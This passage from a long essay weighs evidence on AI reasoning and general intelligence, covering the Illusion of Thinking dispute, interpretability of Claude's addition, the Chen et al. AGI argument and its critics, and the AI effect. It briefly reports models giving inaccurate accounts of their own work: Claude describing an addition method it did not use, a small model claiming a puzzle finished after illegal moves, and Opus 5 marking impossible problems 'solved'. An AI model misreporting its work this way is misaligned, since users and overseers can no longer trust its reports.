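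### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that language models cannot really reason. The researchers tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules, and a simulator checked every move.

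In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks take 31, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

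Shojaee and colleagues found that the models they tested did well on small puzzles, but that accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. This happened at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. As puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less working, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalizes.

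The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared the same month. Alex Lawsen, who credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that Apple had scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution if the boat holds three. He also argued that solutions for large towers ran into limits on how much a model can write, and he cited a model that broke off "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program to solve a 15-disk tower, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

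The River Crossing objection was correct. In Apple's revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and point out that most models had already failed at three. The objection about length is much weaker. Lawsen estimates ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per move, so the 255-move solution to the eight-disk tower needs about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, long before the models could run out of tokens.

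Lawsen's program test does not settle much either. Shojaee and colleagues object that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They also compare the test to letting a calculus student use software, and cite Searle's Chinese room. Forbidding tools is reasonable when testing whether a model can carry out a procedure unaided, but failure then shows only that the model could not do that. People also do long calculations badly in their heads, and schools do not conclude from this that they cannot do mathematics.

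To separate the possible causes, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi in stages, asking for only the next few moves from the current position. The model no longer had to write a long answer, but it still began to fail at about eight disks. Their River Crossing results showed that the size of a puzzle is a poor guide to how much planning it takes. The model easily handled 100 pairs when the boat held four, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few ways to get everyone across safely.

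The most plausible explanation for the Hanoi results is that small slips add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It would finish five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8%, and ten disks practically never. The model is equally reliable on each move at every size, but its scores drop sharply because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. This would also explain why providing the solution procedure didn't help, since a model can still slip when it has the right procedure.

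*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers numbered the disks in random order so that a model could not recite a memorized solution, and the scores still fell along the curve predicted by accumulating errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system that divided the work into single steps completed more than a million moves without a mistake. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a typical error by Qwen3-4B, a small model. It made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk tower, then placed disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with illegal moves and reported that it had finished at move 63, although the puzzle takes 127.

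Occasional slips cannot explain the failures at River Crossing with three pairs. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete all 11 moves about nine times out of ten. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples with more than two pairs because these are rare on the web. If so, the failures would be evidence that those models, at least, relied on familiar patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, had little trouble with the puzzles that use a two-person boat, including the one with three pairs.

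Newer models still have limits on puzzles of this kind. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They again found that accuracy was high on small puzzles and dropped suddenly, often by more than 50%, on larger ones. They had proposed that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, and that a sudden collapse would point to pattern matching. But they also give the formula for accumulating errors, which predicts a sudden collapse in the Tower of Hanoi for any solver that makes occasional mistakes, whether or not it reasons.

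The impossible river crossings raise the separate question of whether a model notices that a problem has no solution. In October 2026, Yang and Wang tested this with engineering problems in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. Some problems described steel beams loaded beyond the point of collapse, so one of the requested quantities did not exist. The models could mark each problem as "solved" or "cannot solve". To check that each model could calculate a design's physical limit, Yang and Wang also asked it ten separate questions that required only that limit.

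| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Possible beams solved | Limits calculated precisely enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

The last column covers both the beams and a second set of problems about spinning disks. When Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was possible for new designs, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible cases with no false alarms. Its earlier answers had made it look unable to recognize an impossible load. In one, it stated that the load exceeded the collapse limit but still marked the problem "solved".

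Opus 5 therefore has the capacity to recognize an impossible design, and a test that asked only for full answers would have wrongly suggested that it lacks this capacity. It is still not safe to connect to design software, because the software will ask for full answers.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes check a suspected cause by examining the model's internals. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to discover how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model and traced which components contributed to an answer. They then suppressed or boosted the corresponding activity in the real model to see whether its output changed as expected.

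When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That is a good account of how people add, but it isn't what Claude had just done. The researchers also found that components used in the sum were active in quite different settings, such as working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. This is evidence of a general method, because memorized exercises would not help there.

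Examining a system's internal workings can also reveal a capacity that its test scores don't show. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network developed a general method while it still had memorized answers to its practice problems, and those answers interfered with its performance on new problems. Its scores improved once further training had removed them, so a tester who relied on earlier scores would have concluded that the network had only memorized.

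Such evidence has practical limits. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A pattern inside a network can also look meaningful but do little to produce the network's behaviour, so experiments that change the pattern are more convincing than those that only detect it.

People could agree on a complete description of the mechanism and still disagree about whether Claude can add. A sceptic could say that Claude gets the last digit from a memorized table, in which 6 and 9 give 5, and that looking things up is not adding. A defender could reply that children memorize the same table. Testing Claude on longer and stranger sums would show how general its method is, but the two would also have to agree on how general a method must be to count as adding.

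### Controls for a fair test

Four precautions would prevent many of these mistakes:

- Use new problems, and check that nothing irrelevant gives away the answers. In an earlier set of Yang and Wang's problems, the size of the stated load or speed was almost enough to identify the impossible designs. In the 2026 set it was little better than a coin toss.
- Change the wording and the form of the answer, then repeat the test on fresh problems. Yang and Wang found that clearer instructions about when to decline helped on their original beams but did not help consistently on new designs.
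- Give people and machines the same instructions, examples, memory aids and opportunities to practise. Some differences will remain, since people get tired and, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, algorithms do not.
- Find out what the model has seen in training. Lin suggests asking whether an answer appears there word for word or nearly so. Outsiders can check this for the few models whose developers publish the training data, but Apple's researchers could only guess how many river-crossing puzzles Claude had read.

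## Does the evidence taken together support a verdict?

Precautions like these make a single test fairer, but people rarely judge one another's intelligence by a single test. They talk to a new colleague, watch her work and gradually form an opinion. In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that anyone who judges AI systems this way should conclude that some already have general intelligence.

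### The case for "yes"

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks set out the argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). In outline it runs:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field or a mind that works like a human one.
3. Current language models do well by increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, up to the level of human experts.
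4. When a person provides such evidence, general intelligence is the best explanation of it, and the same reasoning applies to a machine.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, by which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. It needs "sufficient" breadth and depth, which they explain by pointing to people as a clear case of general intelligence and pocket calculators as a clear case without it. According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

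They think people often ask too much of machines. A physicist can be brilliant even if she speaks only one language and makes mistakes in her own field. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and nobody considers humans less intelligent for lacking a similar ability.

Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, lists three tiers of evidence. The lowest, at the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues claim that the best models reach the first two tiers and point out that few humans reach the third.

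### The argument from other minds

Inferring intelligence from behaviour raises an old philosophical problem. A person has direct access only to her own thoughts, so how does she know that anyone else has any? She might reason by analogy that since she is working out the answer when she pauses over a hard sum, her neighbour is probably doing the same when he pauses over one. But that generalizes from one case, her own.

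Another answer is inference to the best explanation, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman popularized in 1965. One compares hypotheses, picks the one that would best explain the evidence if it were true, and concludes that it is probably true. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) stresses that new information can defeat such a conclusion. Suppose a dinner guest speaks excellent Spanish. The best explanation is that he knows Spanish. If his host then notices an earpiece connecting him to a Spanish friend, the inference fails, although nothing about the conversation has changed.

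Turing raised the problem of other minds in reply to people who said that only a machine itself could know whether it thinks. He argued that the same is true of humans, who get by with a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Chen and colleagues similarly argue that people judge whether others understand by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. They add that people usually credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide.

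### Their replies to objections

Many objections name something that people have and language models lack. Chen and colleagues usually reply that intelligence doesn't require it.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no body by arguing that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated well by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, points out that if general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, and some of those involve controlling a body, the alien may be intelligent without having general intelligence. The words "almost all" allow some exceptions, but Chen and colleagues would need to say which tasks a system may skip.

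They treat agency the same way. They concede that language models typically act only when a user gives them a task, but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, who gave answers only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, objects that some experts think general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them. The oracle example shows that answering questions well can take intelligence, but not that it is enough for *general* intelligence, which is what those experts deny.

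Critics also say that models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things work. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed, such as if a glass bottle fell on thick carpet instead of concrete. This is a sensible test if the questions are new, because a model could answer familiar ones from memory.

Models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they state false things with confidence. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. A commenter at Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge runs out, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Chen and colleagues are right that making things up does not rule out general intelligence, since most people do it too. But the professor's ability to say where her knowledge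 runs out is a good reason to trust her more than the model.

Children can learn a concept from far fewer examples than language models need. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach her level plays just as well as one who needed one year. This is convincing if intelligence depends only on what someone can do now. By Chollet's definition, though, the faster learner is more intelligent, other things being equal.

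The "stochastic parrots" objection is that models only recombine patterns from their training text, so they must fail on truly new problems. Philosophers discussed it in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). One commenter thought that models can only interpolate, filling in gaps between examples they have seen, but added that most of what humans do is interpolation too, even in science. Another replied that inputs to a language model can vary in so many ways that almost anything new lies outside the range of the examples. He thought it more useful to look for general methods inside the models, as Lindsey and colleagues did with addition.

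### Are humans and models equally mysterious?

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) disputes the premise that the inference from behaviour to intelligence works for machines as it does for people. He argues that human minds are natural black boxes, systems judged by their inputs and outputs because their inner workings are unknown, and that nobody has an explanation of what they do other than intelligence. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token. He thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any need for intelligence. To establish AGI, he argues, someone would have to show that the known mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does.

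But engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing what it learned, as Claude's method of addition showed. Vannacci's standard also has an odd consequence for people. In a longer Italian version, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he says that the inference is legitimate for humans because no other adequate explanation of their behaviour is available. If neuroscientists one day explained in full how a chess player's neurons produce her moves, then by his standard they would no longer have grounds to call her intelligent, though most people would say they had discovered how her intelligence works.

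The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a better version of the objection in the comments at Daily Nous. He accepts that people infer intelligence as the best explanation, but insists that they must use all the information they have. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learns that many people have spent years making things that look like apples, a glance is no longer enough. Similarly, knowing that a human answered a question without help is evidence about how he produced the answer, and nobody has that evidence about a language model.

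Maudlin is right about this, and it weakens the claim that models already provide more evidence than people do. When a law student passes her exams, her examiners can assume she has many other abilities, such as following a story or remembering a conversation from last week. They know from long experience of people which abilities go together. They have much less experience of machines, so they can infer less about a model's other abilities from the same exam result.

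But Maudlin also says that good output alone could never be enough, because a giant lookup table could produce it. No actual machine works that way. His doubts about apples are reasonable, and the shopper can resolve them by cutting one open. Researchers can similarly examine how a model works or give it problems that an imitation would fail.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, thinks no such evidence would help. He objects that the definition is too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot use that definition to prove he has found gold and not pyrite. Similarly, breadth and depth do not distinguish real intelligence from mimicry. He also compares AI to stage magic. Penn and Teller's methods could never produce real magic, however good the show, and he thinks computers similarly process symbols without understanding their meaning.

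The comparison with conjuring works for some things but not for proofs, because a machine that prints a correct proof has produced one, whereas a conjuror who seems to saw a woman in half has not done so. Feser can reply that the machine did not understand the proof, but that objection, like Searle's Chinese room, matters only if intelligence requires that kind of understanding. Chen and colleagues say they regard intelligence as a functional property, which depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. As Salvaggio (2026) points out in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, their case depends on this view, and they give people who reject it little reason to change their minds.

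*Turing cycles* (2026) questions even the assumption that looks safest, that humans have general intelligence. It argues that human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the *Nature* title may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence does not exist even in humans, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. The grab-bag view is less extreme, and someone who holds it can still compare people with machines one ability at a time.

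### Benchmarks, reliability and mechanism

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus also replied in *Nature*, and gave a longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI, which originally referred to robust, flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations. They count autonomous pursuit of goals among the original criteria, and cite Legg and Hutter, whose definition does concern an agent with goals. Their complaint about the word "AGI" is fair, but we can't tell from the word's history whether the oracle is intelligent.

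They are more persuasive when they attack the evidence. Benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers often train models on the tests or on similar material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study of medical AI in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, then became unstable after minor changes. A model that gets the diagnosis right without the key information must be relying on something else, so its score is weak evidence of skill at diagnosis.

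This weakens the premise about tiers of evidence, because an expert-level score may not reflect an expert's ability. Their criticism of the Turing test matters less, because conversation is only the lowest tier. They mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed by exploiting gullible judges. But even *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier paper by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and a third author that the reply cites, grants that leading models now routinely pass the test.

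Their other main argument is that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often gave the same ratings. When the evidence was mixed or incomplete, the people lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, but the models usually still gave confident answers. This is good evidence that people and models judged the sources in different ways. But the researchers found this difference by observing more behaviour, so it is an argument for better tests, not for ignoring what models do.

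Quattrociocchi and colleagues also mention pigeons that learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the pictures before. The researchers say that this does not imply abstraction or flexible reasoning. That seems right, although the pigeons clearly could sort new photographs.

Some of the reply's empirical claims look weaker in late 2026 than when it appeared. Quattrociocchi and colleagues said that models did not generalize reliably to novel situations. In March, the best model score was below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. That result fits the claim well. By September, though, Astra could learn the games in about as few actions as people need. The games are much tidier than most real-life situations,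 but models no longer always fail when they meet unfamiliar rules.

The reply also played down AI solutions to Erdős problems, a large collection of open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It attributed the solutions mainly to fast recombination of existing techniques and noted that some of the problems were merely obscure. Researchers who had used AI on these problems largely agreed. In a passage quoted at Leiter Reports, they wrote that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions they had solved. No expert could easily have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so if the proof that OpenAI announced in September is correct, obscurity cannot explain it. However, that proof came from an unreleased model, not from the models people were arguing about in February.

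The claim that models are brittle and sensitive to wording has lasted better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) says that small changes can still mislead models, and that what they say sometimes doesn't match what they do. Opus 5's answers about overloaded beams showed this problem, but those from Astra and Opus 5.5 did not, so it does not affect every model on every task.

The economic evidence is the weakest part of the reply. For the claim that models can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in most jobs, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, which predate all the models in dispute. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is a more recent sign of the same limitation. They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, which nobody can check yet. They add that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI.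 But a firm can also make no money from a very intelligent graduate if it gives her nothing useful to do.

### How much are five passed tests worth?

Chen and colleagues say that no single test is definitive but that evidence accumulates. How fast it accumulates depends on how the tests are related.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can plan. She gives it five planning tests. She expects the model to pass each test 90% of the time if it can plan, and 30% of the time, by luck or a shortcut, if it cannot. A pass is then three times as likely if the model can plan (0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3). Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio.

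The sum is easiest with odds. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. By Bayes' rule, the researcher multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio for each pass. If the tests are independent, meaning that they have no shared shortcut or source of luck, five passes give:

0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 60.75

Those are odds of about 61 to 1 that the model can plan, or a probability of 98%.

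Now suppose the five tests are one puzzle in five wordings, so any model that passes one will pass them all. The other four passes then add no evidence, and the odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%.

Training on similar puzzles would weaken the evidence even more. If it let a model that cannot plan pass 80% of the time instead of 30%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Five passes would then raise the odds only to about 0.45, even if the tests were independent.

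| Invented case | Five passes multiply the odds by | Chance that the model can plan |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests with new puzzles | 243 | 98% |
| Five versions of one test | 3 | 43% |
| Independent tests, but training on similar puzzles | 1.8 | 31% |

The model has a perfect record in all three cases, so someone who saw only its results could not tell whether it almost certainly can plan or probably can't.

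In the first case, a failure would count for more than a pass. A model that can plan fails 10% of the time and one that cannot plan fails 70% of the time, so a single failure divides the odds that the model can plan by seven. Four passes and a failure leave the probability at 74%. This assumes that nothing else caused the failure, such as a harness that erased the model's notes.

The critics can be understood as disputing different numbers in this calculation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly argue that training has made a pass likely whether or not the model has the capacity. Vannacci thinks next-word prediction explains a pass equally well either way, which makes the likelihood ratio 1, so no number of passes would change his estimate. Feser in effect starts with a probability of zero, which no number of passes can raise, whereas someone who started at 1% would reach 71% after five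 independent passes.

It is hard to say how independent the real tests are. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that many AI capabilities rise together as more computing is used in training. This might be because larger models have some general capacity that helps with everything, or because they have seen more of the kind of material that every test contains. The scores would look much the same either way, but the first explanation supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion and the second undermines it.

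### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They compare a system with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score. A total of 100% would count as AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving people many tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. One version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

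The table shows how they scored OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
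| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Summarize the ending of yesterday's novel draft | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
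| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but could not remember a conversation from the day before. Gaps like this make exam results less informative about machines than about people. Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers often hide such gaps with workarounds, such as making up for missing long-term memory by putting an entire history of documents into the text a model reads before each answer. Brockman would count notes as memory if they let the system adapt to its user. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the workaround takes a lot of computation and fails for tasks that last days or weeks. This objection is better than saying that humans remember differently, because it is testable.

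The total score is less useful than the profile of separate scores. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for storing memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) centers on the objection that adding up scores lets strengths hide weaknesses. Multiplying GPT-5's ten scores instead would give a total of zero, because at least one of them is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that weighting the scores equally is a choice.

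A high score would not show that a system can cope with unfamiliar conditions either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that breadth in this framework means covering all ten areas and does not require transfer to new situations. Hendrycks and colleagues do recommend that testers rephrase questions or substitute similar ones to detect models trained on the tests.

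The published scores are now old. In August 2026 the project page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* was still using the original table in November. Newer models would probably do better in some areas, but the most famous recent result, on ARC puzzles, would change the total very little. Hendrycks and colleagues count these puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven points out of ten. Full marks in that category would have raised its total from 57% to 60%.

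Google DeepMind has proposed another graded scale, which compares a system with people skilled at each task. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one would match the top tenth. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reports that, according to the 2025 update of DeepMind's paper, AI has reached only "emerging" AGI, the level below "competent".

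These gradings conflict with Chen and colleagues' verdict partly because they set a higher standard. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not just anyone with a college degree. Chen and colleagues would say that nobody demands such mastery of humans before crediting them with general intelligence.

The zero for storing memories is harder to dismiss, but it is still not decisive. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that severely impairs new memories, and does not think such a deficit shows a lack of general intelligence. One could reply that the cases differ because these patients spent most of their lives learning from experience, which a language model never could. More test results would not resolve this disagreement,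 because both sides accept that the memory is missing.

The evidence supports much firmer verdicts about particular abilities than about general intelligence. People on both sides can accept that GPT-5 was good at mathematics and could not form lasting memories. Whether the best current models have general intelligence is less clear than Chen and colleagues claim. Calling the models generally intelligent is reasonable by their definition, since the models' competence is very broad and often deep. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because too many of the test results may share a source in training. GPT-5 clearly fell short of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and nobody has published the scores that would show how far Astra has closed the gap.

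## Do the standards change when machines meet them, and can they be fixed in advance?

If Astra scored 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, some people who accept that definition today would probably decide that it was incomplete. This would be an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to do something that had seemed to need intelligence, critics replied that it was not really thinking. As a result, successful programs move into other fields and AI researchers are left with the problems they have not solved, which she called an "odd paradox." Software that reads printed text, for example, began as AI research, but most people who scan a receipt today think of it as ordinary software.

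The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a slightly different point in 2002, that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as just computation. Language models succeed at many tasks although nobody fully understands how, so they fit McCorduck's description better than Brooks's. Vannacci's argument that next-word prediction already explains what the models do is closer to Brooks's point.

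*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) traces the problem to the beginning of the field. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal for a 1956 workshop but did not define intelligence in it. Research groups then picked particular abilities, such as reasoning or using language, and each judged progress by its own standards. What counted as intelligence shifted as systems succeeded. On this account, the shift doesn't require bad faith, because researchers had no shared definition to abandon.

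Chen and colleagues are less forgiving, and accuse sceptics of moving the standard to whatever machines cannot yet do. Chess is a good test of this accusation because people wrote down beforehand what they thought a chess machine would prove.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1950 Claude Shannon wrote that people generally think skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon were more hopeful in 1958, writing that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence would beat every human at chess. He imagined such a program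 turning down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess. In February 1996 it won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who went on to win the match. Kasparov wrote afterwards that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. Hofstadter instead told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a chess player could bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

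An improved Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½, examining about 200 million positions a second. The computer scientist Drew McDermott then used the same comparison with flight to argue for the other side. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Kasparov's view moved in the other direction, and by 2010 he was writing that Deep Blue had been intelligent only the way a programmable alarm clock is.

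Chen and colleagues could cite this as a retreat. Faced with Shannon's choice, Hofstadter restricted the concept of thinking within days of watching a machine play well.

But Hofstadter also had a good reason. His 1979 guess was a testable claim, and Deep Blue refuted it by beating the champion without general intelligence. People had treated chess as a sign of intelligence because a human player can examine very few positions and needs judgement to choose them. A machine that examines 200 million a second needs much less judgement. McCarthy, who thought chess could serve AI as the fruit fly had served genetics, complained in 1997 that programmers had in effect been holding fruit-fly races, concentrating on winning and learning little about thought.

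For chess itself, this more charitable reading is the better one, but what some people proposed next is harder to defend. Two months after the rematch, a *New York Times* article suggested the board game Go as the real test and said that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. Go offers far more possible moves at each turn than chess, so searching through them helps less. Yet when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, few people concluded that AI was nearly as good as the real thing. Engineers had again built a program that could only play one game. People could have foreseen this problem in 1997, since Deep Blue plainly could only play chess.

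Something similar may now be happening with language. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes how Western thinkers from Aristotle onwards set humans apart by language and reason, and how early modern writers treated physical abilities as less important. Now that chatbots apparently use language as well as people do, Pothos and Widdows identify their remaining limitations as the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. They apply the same requirements to animals and conclude that many animals meet all of them except complex language, which is some defence against the suspicion that they have retreated to whatever chatbots lack.

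### Telling an honest revision from a retreat

Someone who changes a test after a machine passes it may be right to do so. A revision deserves trust if it meets three conditions:

1. The reviser can state the flaw in the old test without mentioning who passed it. "Engineers can build a program that wins at chess and does nothing else" is such a flaw. "A machine won, so winning can't take intelligence" is not.
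2. The reviser names the new test, and says what a pass would show, before the system in question takes it.
3. Humans are held to the new test too. If failing it would not count against a person's intelligence, it should not count against a machine's.

ARC Prize's move from its first two tests to ARC-AGI-3 fares well against these conditions. The earlier tests had a flaw that would spoil them for any system: developers could train models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, months before Astra's release, and tried the games on people first.

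ARC Prize also risked being wrong. It recalled in September that, before the launch, it had expected that even an AI able to finish a game might need many more actions than a person. Astra, using the harness that preserved its reasoning, took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize published this result and called it a material milestone.

The meaning of a pass was less clear. ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, but Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributes the claim in its title to the foundation. Chollet claimed more cautiously that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. By that standard he should count Astra's result as real progress, and he can go on denying that it is AGI without retreating from his position.

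In the second case, Marcus answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage instead of the Hendrycks definition, which he had helped write. Forrester calls this moving the goalposts outward. But Marcus and Brundage published the tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in December 2024, before the Hendrycks definition existed and about twenty months before Astra's release, so Marcus did not invent them to exclude Astra.

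However, Marcus has not rejected the older definition as flawed. He still cited it with approval in his reply to Chen and colleagues, so he is using two standards at once. The ten tasks are also a poor test of general intelligence in people. Marcus and Brundage say that four of them push to the limits of the most proficient humans, but almost everyone who fails to win a Nobel Prize still has general intelligence. They drew the list from earlier essays that covered both AGI and intelligence on a par with leading humans. Forrester is right that these differ, although the charge of moving the goalposts is unfair.

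Sceptics can also get the facts wrong without changing any standard. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes an attempt to reproduce some errors that Marcus had reported, in tasks such as making a table of US states. GPT-4o left out several states, but OpenAI's newer model, o1, listed all fifty and added a column counting the vowels in each name. Marcus was right, according to the post, that AI agents were not yet working well. A critic who finds an important gap in every new model can fairly keep answering "not yet", as long as he drops each complaint when it stops being true.

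### Looser definitions and the ELIZA effect

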